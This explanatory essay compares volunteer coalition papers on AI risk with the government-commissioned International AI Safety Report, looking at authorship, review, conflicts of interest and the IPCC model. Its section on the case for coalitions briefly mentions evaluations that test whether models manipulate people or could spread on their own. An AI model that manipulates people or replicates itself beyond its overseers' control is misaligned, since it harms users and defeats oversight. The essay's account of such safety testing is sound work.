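# Government-commissioned international AI safety reports and the volunteer coalition papers before them

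## Two ways to produce a joint expert report on AI risk

In a joint expert report on AI risk, dozens of researchers set out what harm artificial intelligence could do and, sometimes, what governments and companies should do about it. The two kinds are coalition papers and commissioned reports. From 2018 on, researchers who had chosen one another wrote coalition papers on their own initiative and posted them online. A government or intergovernmental body asks for a commissioned report and sets its rules. In November 2023, the governments at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support such a report. The first result was the interim version of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, with the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio as chair and a panel of states' nominees to advise him.

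Government-commissioned reports and volunteer coalition papers are produced in very different ways, and a minister deciding how far to rely on one needs to know how it was produced. Readers can easily confuse the two because both are long, carry famous names, including Bengio's, and cover many of the same dangers.

### Preprints and peer review

The coalition papers appeared as preprints, which are papers that authors post publicly without waiting for a journal to review them. Computer scientists usually post preprints on arXiv, a free online archive whose volunteer moderators check that each submission is on topic and looks like scholarship but do not referee it. Preprints appeal to researchers because they are fast. Papers typically appear on arXiv within a day, according to Scientific American, while authors who go to a traditional journal often wait half a year or more.

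Peer review takes up much of that wait. A journal editor sends the manuscript to a few independent specialists, who look for errors, missing evidence and claims the data don't support. The authors respond and revise, and the editor then accepts or rejects the paper. Plenty of bad work still gets through, since reviewers rarely rerun an experiment. But readers of a journal article know that a few people with no stake in its success read it closely and could have delayed its publication. Preprint readers lack that assurance, and *Does it feel like a scientific paper?*, a study of how preprint servers screen submissions, discusses the resulting concern that flawed or misleading research spreads. A coalition paper with thirty authors has been read by thirty people, but this only partly makes up for the lack of peer review because they all wanted it published.

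Posting coalition papers as preprints has since become harder. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, as HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* explains. arXiv said it made the change because of a flood of submissions that language models had made fast and easy to write. Coalition papers tend to mix review and position paper, so where the rule applies, a group can no longer post its paper on arXiv before it has been peer-reviewed and accepted.

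Commissioned reports do not normally go through a journal either. The commissioning body's rules determine who reviews them, so they can receive far more scrutiny than a journal would give, or less.

### Synthesis and argument

A synthesis report gathers and weighs the existing research on a question to show what specialists have established and where they still disagree. It presents no new experiments or theory. A policy paper starts from a problem and argues for a response.

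For example, some tests are meant to detect whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. In a synthesis, the authors would explain what the tests measure and how often they miss something. In a policy paper, they might argue that the law should forbid the release of any model that fails. Policy authors may cite the same studies, but they can choose the ones relevant to their argument, and nobody expects them to present the strongest opposing arguments.

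Evidence syntheses and policy papers overlap. Someone has to decide which dangers a synthesis covers, and giving one risk forty pages and another two is a kind of advice to readers, whatever the rules about neutrality. Policy papers also often contain a respectable survey of the evidence.

### Five questions

The comparison between coalition papers and commissioned reports turns on five questions:

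1. Who asked for the document, for what purpose and within what limits? (Together these make up its mandate.)
2. Who chose its authors?
3. Who reviewed it, and could the reviewers force a change?
4. May it recommend policy?
5. What authority does it claim?

The answers to these questions can vary independently. A government could commission a report and let its authors recommend whatever they liked, and a self-selected group could submit its work to the strictest journal in the field. The last question, where a report's authority comes from, probably causes the most confusion. A coalition paper's authority comes from its arguments and its signatories' reputations. A commissioned report's authority also depends on the procedure used to produce it, so its claim to be more than its authors' opinion is only as strong as that procedure.

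### How the IPCC works

People most often invoke the procedure of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio describes the AI report as inspired by it. The panel's members are countries. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988 to give policymakers regular assessments of climate science, according to the IPCC's overview of its work.

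Those countries control the start of every report. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2013), a scoping meeting drafts an outline, and member governments then decide whether to have the report and settle its scope, schedule and budget. Kari De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on observation of the panel's plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, describes arguments beginning at this stage, with delegates weighing the terms in an outline one by one. Some have opposed even the term "fossil fuel", because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming.

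Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the IPCC's Bureau, a group of office-holders elected by the member governments, chooses them. The Bureau may also pick experts who were not nominated but whom it knows through their publications. It has to aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of new and experienced authors. In Britain, an official in the energy ministry submits the nominations, as the UK government (2025) told applicants for the current round. Author teams may include people from industry and non-profit organisations, and the IPCC (2024) encourages nominees who are not selected to serve as reviewers. For its Seventh Assessment Report, now under way, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 experts from 111 countries out of 3,771 nominees. Just over half come from developing countries and countries with economies in transition.

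Review then proceeds in rounds, which the IPCC (2024) sets out in a factsheet:

- Experts comment on a first draft. Any interested expert may take part, and for the Fifth Assessment Report reviewers simply declared their own expertise.
- Experts and governments comment together on a second draft, along with a first version of the summary for policymakers, the short text that most officials and journalists actually read.
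- Governments alone send written comments on the final draft of that summary.

The Sixth Assessment Report drew 206,478 comments. About 61,500 were on first drafts, about 131,000 were on second drafts, and fewer than 14,000 came in the final round, which was open only to governments. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. Independent Review Editors, normally two to four per chapter including one from the Bureau, ensure that the authors give substantive comments proper consideration. The IPCC keeps the drafts confidential until the work is finished, then publishes them with the comments and replies, which few journals do, so outsiders can check how the authors handled an objection.

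The rules call for a summary that is "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". Authors may describe the consequences of different courses of action, but they may not tell governments which to take.

### Line-by-line approval

The IPCC's most distinctive step is the last one, in which governments meet in plenary and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The full report, which can run to thousands of pages, receives only "acceptance". Under the IPCC's rules, this means that governments consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line, and its cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail". The common claim that every government has signed off on the IPCC's science is therefore accurate for the summary but only loosely true of the full report.

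According to De Pryck, the sessions usually last a week, or two when held online. Authors sit on a podium while delegates go through the draft and amend it with tracked changes. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they and the authors form a "huddle" at the back of the room or in the corridor. If many object, the chair sends the matter to a contact group led by two government delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. A dispute over a sentence can end in agreement, deletion, or a note of disagreement in the summary or the minutes of the meeting. Delegates generally prefer the minutes because they dislike seeing their country named in the summary. Changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the panel to severe criticism, so the authors have something close to a veto over wording, though they are under strong pressure to compromise.

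Governments that go through this process find it hard to disown the result. States are generally expected not to dispute approved statements later in the UN climate negotiations. The IPCC (2024) says that government endorsement underpins the authority of its reports, and De Pryck, who is critical of much of the process, counts it among the main reasons for the panel's standing with policymakers. Civil society groups have also used approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. Some of the editing is political, but most government comments make the text clearer, according to De Pryck, and summaries usually end up longer than the drafts.

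The drawback is that governments can weaken or remove what they do not like. In 2014, while the Paris Agreement was under negotiation, several governments opposed including a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked in the summary on cutting emissions. Some authors complained afterwards that it had become a summary by policymakers instead of one for them. In the same assessment, a paragraph on climate justice nearly disappeared from the overall synthesis. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalls that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" once the authors threatened to resign. De Pryck also warns that authors who know a government's red lines may censor themselves before the session starts, which is harder to see.

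Governments do approve some contested findings. One was the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can emit before warming passes a given limit. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the IPCC's work, covers its history up to the approval session of September 2013. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and critics said that a key figure left out every other greenhouse gas. The IPCC authors had expected opposition because of review comments and rumours, and had prepared their chapter for it. The passage was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved.

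Approving a report binds governments less than defenders of the process sometimes suggest. The United States approved the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming, but had a statement put in the record that its approval did not endorse all the findings. At the UN climate conference that followed, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that it intended to leave the IPCC, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal.

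Government control of the schedule can also delay a report, even if governments don't edit a line of it. By October 2026 member countries had failed at six meetings in a row to agree when to publish the three main volumes of the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the talks in Addis Ababa. Some countries want all three published in time for the UN's 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in favor of publishing the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions after that review. At a resumed online session on 4 December, countries agreed on a budget for 2027, which lets drafting continue, but put off the timeline decision until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

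Most findings in a climate report still hold after a delay of a year or two, but an AI report delayed that long would describe systems that were several generations old. Anyone who wants "an IPCC for AI" therefore has to say which parts of the IPCC they mean. Broad nomination of authors and published replies to reviewers take work but could fit a yearly report. Line-by-line approval by governments is much harder to fit, but it is a good part of why governments treat the IPCC's summaries as their own.

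### The documents in order of date

- **February 2018:** *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a coalition paper.
- **April 2020:** *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a coalition paper.
- **October 2023:** *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a coalition paper.
- **17 May 2024:** the interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a commissioned report.
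- **May 2024:** *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, the October 2023 paper as revised for the journal *Science*.
- **January 2025:** the first full edition of the commissioned report, under its new name, the International AI Safety Report.
- **February 2026:** the second edition of the International AI Safety Report.
- **From February 2026:** the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed that month.

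## Coalition papers with self-selected authors, 2018 to 2023

The first coalition papers appeared nearly six years before governments agreed at Bletchley Park to support an international AI safety report. Five of these papers show how researchers who share a worry come to write a joint document, and how much a reader can infer from the author list.

The earliest of these papers, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), examined how criminals, terrorists and repressive governments might use AI against people over the following five years or so. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by a larger group with some of the same leaders, explored ways for outsiders to check developers' claims about the safety, security, fairness and privacy of their systems.

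The other three papers all date from 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) argued that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for the most capable models. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023), which had the most famous authors, came out on 24 October, eight days before the Bletchley summit opened. It warned that humanity could irreversibly lose control of AI systems and recommended what governments and companies should do about it.

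| Paper | Posted | Authors | Institutions | Authors at an AI developer | Meeting beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | February 2018 | 26 | about 15 | 3 (12%) | Oxford, February 2017 |
| Brundage and colleagues | April 2020 | 59 | 30 | 15 (25%) | San Francisco, April 2019 |
| Shevlane and colleagues | May 2023 | 21 | 12 | 13 (62%) | two events, February 2023 |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | 24 | 22 | 8 (33%) | workshop on a draft |
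| Bengio and colleagues | October 2023 | 24 | about 14 | 0 | none mentioned |

The company figures cover authors who listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm. They leave out two people at the security firm Endgame in 2018, one at the chipmaker Intel in 2020, and one in July 2023 who did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. They include people who also listed another affiliation, such as Gillian Hadfield, who listed the University of Toronto and OpenAI. The zero for October 2023 needs a qualification, given below under conflicts of interest.

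### How the groups formed

The 2018 report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chaired the workshop. On the first day, specialists briefed the participants on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and the participants then split up to discuss possible attacks and defences. A smaller group came back on the second day, agreed that someone should write a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and feasible. The workshop ran under the Chatham House rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not say who had said it.

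Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to some other specialists. Sixteen of the 36 people on the published attendance list became authors, as did ten people who were not on it. Eleven of the 26 authors worked at the two chairs' institutes.

The 2020 report began much the same way. Some of its eventual authors prepared a white paper on trust in AI, then invited people from universities, industry labs and civil society to a workshop in San Francisco. Of the 35 people on the workshop's printed list, 14 became authors. Five corresponding authors then led the writing. Two worked at OpenAI, and a third had done part of the work while there. Specialists drafted the subsections on their own fields, and after the first round the leaders recruited authors with expertise the workshop had lacked.

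This report began as a study of trust in AI development generally. Brundage and colleagues say they narrowed it step by step, largely because external reviewers' comments persuaded them that they were overreaching. Those reviewers each read particular portions, and the authors say nobody formally peer-reviewed the whole report.

The two papers from the middle of 2023 had closer ties to the companies. Ten of the May paper's 21 authors, including the first two, worked at Google DeepMind. Shevlane and colleagues thank 22 people for comments, along with the participants in two events that February, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities. Jade Leung of OpenAI, who is also an author, was one of the workshop's three organisers.

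Six people convened the July paper and set its direction. Leung and Cullen O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart at Google DeepMind. The other three came from research or policy organisations: the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They held a workshop on a draft, and the acknowledgements list 35 non-authors who gave feedback.

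Anderljung and colleagues also explain who counted as an author. People could qualify by giving detailed feedback on the draft or by taking part in the workshop. The 2020 report had a similar rule, under which reviewing a section was enough. Journals do not list reviewers as authors. Including them credits people who did real work, but it also means that some of the review came from people who are counted as authors.

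The October paper mentions no convener, workshop or outside reader. Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann of the Quebec institute Mila are listed last, with a note that they contributed equally, which usually marks the people who did most of the drafting. A revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in *Science* in May 2024, the same month as the interim report. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem lists this version as peer-reviewed.

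### From research agendas to licences

The recommendations became a good deal more demanding over these six years. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues made four, all of them fairly gentle:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses.
- AI researchers should take seriously that others could misuse their work, and let this influence what they study.
- The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
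- More kinds of people should join the discussion.

The more contentious idea was that AI researchers might sometimes publish less. For instance, a lab might assess the risks of a result before releasing it, or let customers use a model without giving them the code. The paper presented these as questions to investigate and stressed that openness has well-recognised benefits.

The ten recommendations of 2020 are more concrete, and most are directed at AI developers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to attack their own systems in "red team" exercises, pay outsiders who find biases and safety flaws, and share information about incidents. They also want a task force to work out how to conduct and fund third-party audits. Other recommendations cover audit trails for safety-critical systems, research into how models reach their outputs, tools for protecting privacy, and secure hardware.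 They want at least one lab to measure in detail how much computing power a single project uses, and governments to pay for far more computing power at universities so that academics can run large models and check what companies say about them.

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues defined an extreme risk as one that could kill tens of thousands of people, cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disrupt society to a comparable degree. They recommended dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something harmful, such as break into computer systems or help build a weapon, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. They said developers should delay training or release if the results are worrying. They also asked policymakers to track dangerous capabilities, require external audits of highly capable models,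 and include these evaluations in the rules on deployment.

In the July paper, Anderljung and colleagues start from the view that industry self-regulation probably won't be enough. They propose that regulators have a process for setting safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing (through registration and reporting, for example), and a way to enforce compliance. For enforcement, they consider letting a supervisory authority punish violations, or requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. Their minimum standards are risk assessment before deployment, scrutiny by outside experts, deployment decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after deployment. They admit that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a law.

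The shortest paper, by Bengio and colleagues, makes the most far-reaching proposals. It calls on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It says regulators should require model registration, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers, and get access to advanced systems before release. Developers should be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments must be ready to license development and to pause it. Until such rules exist, companies should publish "if-then commitments", which set out the safety measures they will take if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability.

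From the first of these papers to the last, the recommendations to governments went from talking to researchers more often to having the power to stop a company's training run.

### What a signature means

Several of these groups loosened the convention that a scientist who signs a paper normally stands behind it. Brundage and colleagues noted on the first page of their 2020 report that "inclusion as author does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report". They exempted the five corresponding authors, who presumably do endorse the whole. Anderljung and colleagues included a similar note in their July 2023 paper: "inclusion as an author does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper". They made no exception, even for the six people who set the paper's direction, and added that no author's employer endorses it either.

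The 2018 report has a disclaimer of this kind only for workshop participants, but near the end Brundage and colleagues concede that "many disagreements" remain between the co-authors, without saying what they are. Neither the May 2023 paper nor the October paper has a note on its first page or in its acknowledgements, so readers can apply the normal convention to both.

A note like this greatly weakens the claim that many experts agree. The 2020 report has 59 authors and ten recommendations. If the five corresponding authors accept all ten and each of the other 54 rejects exactly one, support for each recommendation depends on how the rejections are distributed. If they are spread evenly, every recommendation has 53 or 54 supporters. If all 54 reject the same one, nine recommendations are unanimous and the tenth has five supporters. The note is equally compatible with both cases, so readers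 know only that between five and 59 people support any particular recommendation.

This is an extreme example, and the real disagreements were probably milder, since it's hard to imagine someone signing a report whose main argument they reject. A reader can fairly conclude that 59 people contributed to the report and were willing to have their names on it. That is decent evidence that the ideas deserve a hearing, but an official who cites the report as evidence that 59 experts want, say, bounties for safety flaws is claiming more than the authors did.

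Brundage and colleagues explain that they included such a note because, with so many authors and so broad a subject, it was difficult to ensure that everyone fully supported everything throughout the writing. A group in that position can cut the text to what everyone accepts, lose some authors, or print a disclaimer. A disclaimer is at least honest, and it lets a hardware specialist contribute a section on chips without forming a view on auditing.

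Bengio and his co-authors chose a short format. Their paper runs to less than four pages without references, and they call it a "consensus paper". The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, one of the signatories' institutions, announced it on its website as a consensus paper by "top AI experts" (*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, 2023). The consensus is among the signatories, who could choose one another, but the description is easy to misread as meaning that AI experts in general agree. Bengio and his co-authors don't believe that themselves. In the abstract of the 2024 version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they write that there is a lack of consensus about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them, and a few lines later they again call the text a consensus paper.

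A policymaker can learn more about agreement from a short text without a disclaimer than from a long one with a disclaimer. For example, anyone can safely cite the October paper as evidence that 24 researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, want governments to be ready to pause AI development.

### The case for working this way

Self-organised authors can publish quickly. Shevlane and colleagues held their two events in February 2023 and posted their paper in May. The October paper was available before delegates travelled to Bletchley, and the *Science* version followed seven months later. It came out at the same time as the next summit, in Seoul, according to the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). Seven months is reasonable for a journal, but a government that waited for the reviewed version would not have had it for the first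 summit.

The method isn't inherently fast, though. The 2018 and 2020 reports each appeared about a year after their workshops, which is no quicker than many journals. Long texts and large groups take time whoever organises them. But the volunteers could move quickly when the occasion called for it, since no rule required another round of comments.

The greater advantage of these papers is probably their frankness. IPCC delegates have argued over whether an outline may contain the term "fossil fuel", and a similar gathering seems unlikely to have approved some of what these groups wrote. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) said that AI-assisted surveillance and propaganda were most worrying in authoritarian states. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020), which had ten OpenAI affiliates among its authors, said that large parts of the public did not trust the leading AI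 developers to regulate themselves, and that the companies' ethics principles were not binding. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" (October 2023) could demand a third of research budgets for safety and ethics because no finance ministry had to approve the number.

Coalition authors could also be frank about their own shortcomings. An appendix to the 2020 report describes how it was produced and lists who was missing from the authors' workshop. Few official bodies publish anything so unflattering about their own meetings. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and people of colour were under-represented. The authors would also have liked more people with disabilities, more people from low-income communities, and a wider range of countries, political views and religions.

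In 2023, the people who knew most about what the newest models could do were often the people building and testing them. Shevlane and colleagues argue that a developer's own evaluations are irreplaceable, because its staff know how the model was designed and can examine it more deeply than a customer who only sends it questions. They could draw on work in progress at their own employers, such as a Google DeepMind project to test models for manipulation with a game in which the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. They also report that ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether they could spread on their own. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, was a co-author. A panel that barred everyone with a company connection would have had to learn much of this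 second-hand.

### Who gets invited

The most obvious objection is that the authors invited one another. The five papers' author lists contain 154 names but only 121 different people. Twenty-four people signed more than one paper, eight signed at least three, and Shahar Avin signed four. The 2018 and 2020 reports have ten authors in common, and the May and July 2023 papers have seven. Some of the outside readers for each 2023 paper were also authors on the other. The May authors thank four of the July authors for comments or discussion, and the July authors thank four of the May authors.

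The coalitions were also geographically narrow. Every institution on the 2018 paper's title page was in the United States or Britain, and the two papers from mid-2023 added only Canada.

People who join a project on catastrophic AI risk tend to take the risk seriously already. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That figure is alarmingly high for any technology, but it is still a minority of the respondents. However many worried experts these papers list as authors, a government can't tell from the lists what proportion of all experts are worried.

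Defenders can reply that every specialist field starts small, and that in 2018 few people had studied both machine learning and security policy. The groups also made some effort to reach beyond their friends. One of the four recommendations of 2018 was to involve a wider range of people, and the 2020 leaders looked for authors with expertise they lacked. Both groups published their attendance lists, which made it possible to support this objection with numbers. The October 2023 paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, weakens the objection most. Only four of its 24 authors had signed any of the earlier four papers, and four worked at universities in China. One co-author wrote in a comment on an online forum copy that the participation of leading academics from both China and the West was a reason for having worked on the paper.

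The reply holds for some uses of the papers but not others. Officials deciding which dangers to look into can check the arguments themselves, so it hardly matters that the people pointing out those dangers know each other. But for finding out what the field as a whole believes, a survey of a properly drawn sample would be far better than any coalition paper.

### Who pays the authors

The second objection is that many authors had a financial interest in the subject. In the May 2023 paper, nearly two-thirds of authors worked for companies whose products it discusses. In the July paper, a third had company affiliations. That paper raises the possibility of licences for the most advanced models, which can protect established firms from newcomers that often can't afford lawyers and compliance departments. The claim that nothing can replace a developer's internal tests may well be correct, but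 developers would also like regulators to believe it.

A defender would point out that the first page lists the authors' affiliations, and that much of what they recommend, such as compulsory external audits and delayed training runs, would cost their employers money. It would be odd to lobby for such measures on an employer's behalf. Anderljung and colleagues also acknowledge the dangers of overregulation and stifling innovation, and aim their proposals at a small class of very capable and expensive models.

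The October paper offers a rough test of company influence, since none of its authors listed an AI company. Its recommendations were largely the same as those of the earlier papers, including registration, access for regulators before deployment, and licences for the most dangerous systems. One would expect quite different recommendations if company employees had bent the earlier papers towards their employers' interests. The October paper was blunter, however, saying governments "must be prepared" to use licensing, which the July paper had presented as an option to consider. Its call for a third of research budgets also has no counterpart in the July paper's summary of its proposals. This pattern fits the idea that company authors soften the wording more than they change the direction. The evidence is thin, since the October authors had read the earlier papers and cite both in support of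 their own recommendations.

The test is also imperfect because the October paper had some ties to industry, although the co-author described it in the same forum comment as having had "no participation from industry". According to the acknowledgements in the *Science* version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Pieter Abbeel had co-founded the robotics company Covariant and was a partner in an investment firm, and Dawn Song was president of Oasis Labs. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind. Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind only after the group had written the manuscript. Gillian Hadfield had been a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and had listed the company as an affiliation in the July paper.

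Professors of computer science often have company roles, so none of this is scandalous, and the disclosures don't make clear whether each role already applied in October 2023. But readers of the preprint saw only universities and research institutes. They learned about the rest when the paper reached a journal, where authors routinely have to declare competing interests. The defence that everyone can see the affiliations therefore holds only to the extent that the title page is complete. A preprint can include a full declaration just as easily, and a coalition that wants governments to act on its advice has good reason to include one.

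Ties to government, like ties to companies, could create conflicts of interest. According to the same acknowledgements, David Krueger had been a research director for the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, so at least one volunteer had worked for the government that would soon commission its own report.

### What happens to disagreement

The third objection is that a self-organised group does not have to report dissent. Someone who is unhappy with a draft can argue, give in, or leave, and if they leave, the published paper usually does not mention it. Of the 35 people at the San Francisco workshop, 21 are not listed as authors on the 2020 report. Most were probably busy, and the report thanks several of them for commenting on drafts. But if one of them had left because they thought the recommendations were wrong, readers could not tell from the report.

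The groups voluntarily recorded some disagreement. Brundage and colleagues mention that people at the Oxford workshop were very sceptical about formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended), at least for modern AI, and that some attendees thought the greatest threat from AI was the concentration of power in the organisations that control it. They gave this second view, a fundamental disagreement with a report about criminals and terrorists, one sentence in an appendix, where they explain that they had decided to concentrate on direct misuse. That decision was defensible, but the people who disagreed with it had no right to a paragraph of their own, and readers could not find out who they were because of the Chatham House rule.

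One reply is that dissenters never needed space in someone else's paper, because they could post a rebuttal as a preprint within days, for free. This was a fair answer in 2023, but it has become weaker since arXiv began to require prior peer review for position papers in computer science. Policymakers may also read the paper with the famous names and never come across the rebuttal.

Recording disagreement need not be elaborate, though a second reply is that negotiating over dissenting statements would use up the time the method saves. The Oxford group had already voted on its countermeasures in February 2017, but its account of the workshop doesn't give the result. A one-page table showing how many authors backed each recommendation, and naming those who objected, would have given readers more information about expert agreement than any authorship note. Most of the work would have been sending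 round a form.

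## How governments commissioned a report and wrote its rules, November 2023 to February 2024

While volunteers were writing the coalition papers of 2023, several people proposed a permanent body to advise governments on what AI could do and how dangerous it was. They repeatedly cited the IPCC as a model. The UK government took up the idea in October, won other countries' support for a smaller version in November, and published the rules for the work in February 2024.

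### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper from July, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to assess issues such as dangerous uses of advanced systems and the effects of regulation on innovation. Possible models for the commission included the IPCC and the bodies that assess biodiversity and the ozone layer. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, called for a global panel modeled on the IPCC. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that her panel would include technology firms as well as scientists and independent experts.

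The most detailed plan came from people in the industry. On 19 October, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The panel would collect what was known about existing models, estimate what was coming, and give companies a trusted body to report to. It would not do primary research or propose policy.

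Eight days later the two men and five others, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). They asked for stable funding and analysis free of commercial bias. Under the heading "Impartial", however, they included respect for companies' intellectual property, so that developers would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. This was practical, since the developers had most of the information, but it is an odd definition of impartiality. A panel that relies on companies' goodwill for its facts may hesitate to publish the unflattering ones.

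Suleyman and Schmidt named their proposed panel after the IPCC but gave it no role for governments. They wanted computer scientists to run it instead of "political appointees or diplomats". They said the IPCC works this way, which is only partly true, because governments settle the outlines of its reports and approve the summaries.

*AI hysteria is out of control* (2023), in the online magazine Spiked, argued that experts, more than politicians or the public, were the source of the most outlandish claims about AI, so a panel of experts would not be impartial. The objection applies to all these plans, as it would to any expert body on any subject, but the coalition papers gave it some force because their authors had chosen one another. Anyone designing an official panel had to decide who would pick the experts and what would happen to those in the minority.

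On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, said he would propose "a truly global expert panel" to publish a report on the state of AI science (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). The countries and organisations attending the summit would nominate the panel's members. Governments would again have a role, but only in choosing the members, not in editing the report.

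### What the countries agreed to support

The UK government's one-page *Statement by the Chair on 2 November 2023* (2023) sets out the agreement made that day. The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Bengio would chair the report with support from a group of leading AI academics, and representatives of the countries would form an Expert Advisory Panel.

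Under Sunak's plan of a week earlier, the nominated experts would have published the report. Now they would advise the people writing it. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) still described a global panel that would publish a report. He also said that "the whole international community" had agreed, though the statement lists 29 countries and the European Union.

The UK government set tight limits on the work:

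- The report would have a "narrowly defined scope": the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier models.
- It would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further research, but produce no new material.
- It would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.
- It would appear before the next summit, which left about six months.

The ban on recommendations probably made the agreement possible. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records several ambitious ideas, such as presuming a model dangerous until proven safe and writing companies' voluntary commitments into law. Participants left these for later summits. They also disagreed about which risks to prioritize, and some argued that wider social harms might themselves threaten democracy and human rights. The United States, China and Saudi Arabia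 could all support a summary of the science without settling these questions.

Companies held much of the evidence about the newest models. Because of the ban on new material, the report could use that evidence only if the companies published it. Suleyman and Schmidt had imagined a body that developers would report to. The statement includes no such arrangement, even though the UK was launching an AI Safety Institute that same week to test models before release.

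### Who gave the mandate

It is easy to confuse the claim that the UK commissioned the report with the claim that the countries at Bletchley Park did.

According to the documents of November 2023, the UK commissioned the report and other countries supported it. The Chair's statement says that the UK, "as host of the AI Safety Summit", "has commissioned" Bengio and would also set up the Secretariat, the staff who run the process. The UK government said that its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had commissioned him. The other countries "agreed to support" the report and, according to the Chair's summary, "welcomed the UK's initiative". Sunak added that every country had committed to nominate experts. The UK issued both the statement and the summary as chair of the summit, so they are its own account.

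Later descriptions give the other countries a larger part. In his foreword to the interim report, which the UK government published in May 2024, Bengio wrote that the work "was commissioned at" the summit, without saying who commissioned it. The abstract of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that the attending nations "mandated" the report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the origin in three ways. A foreword refers to a mandate from world leaders, the executive summary says that the attending governments "initiated" the report, and a page about the series says only that it "was created following" the summit. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still says that the UK commissioned Bengio.

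Some thirty governments "agreed to support" the report, which is good evidence that they wanted it to exist and would each provide an expert. Their support does not imply that they accept its contents, and the interim report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent their views.

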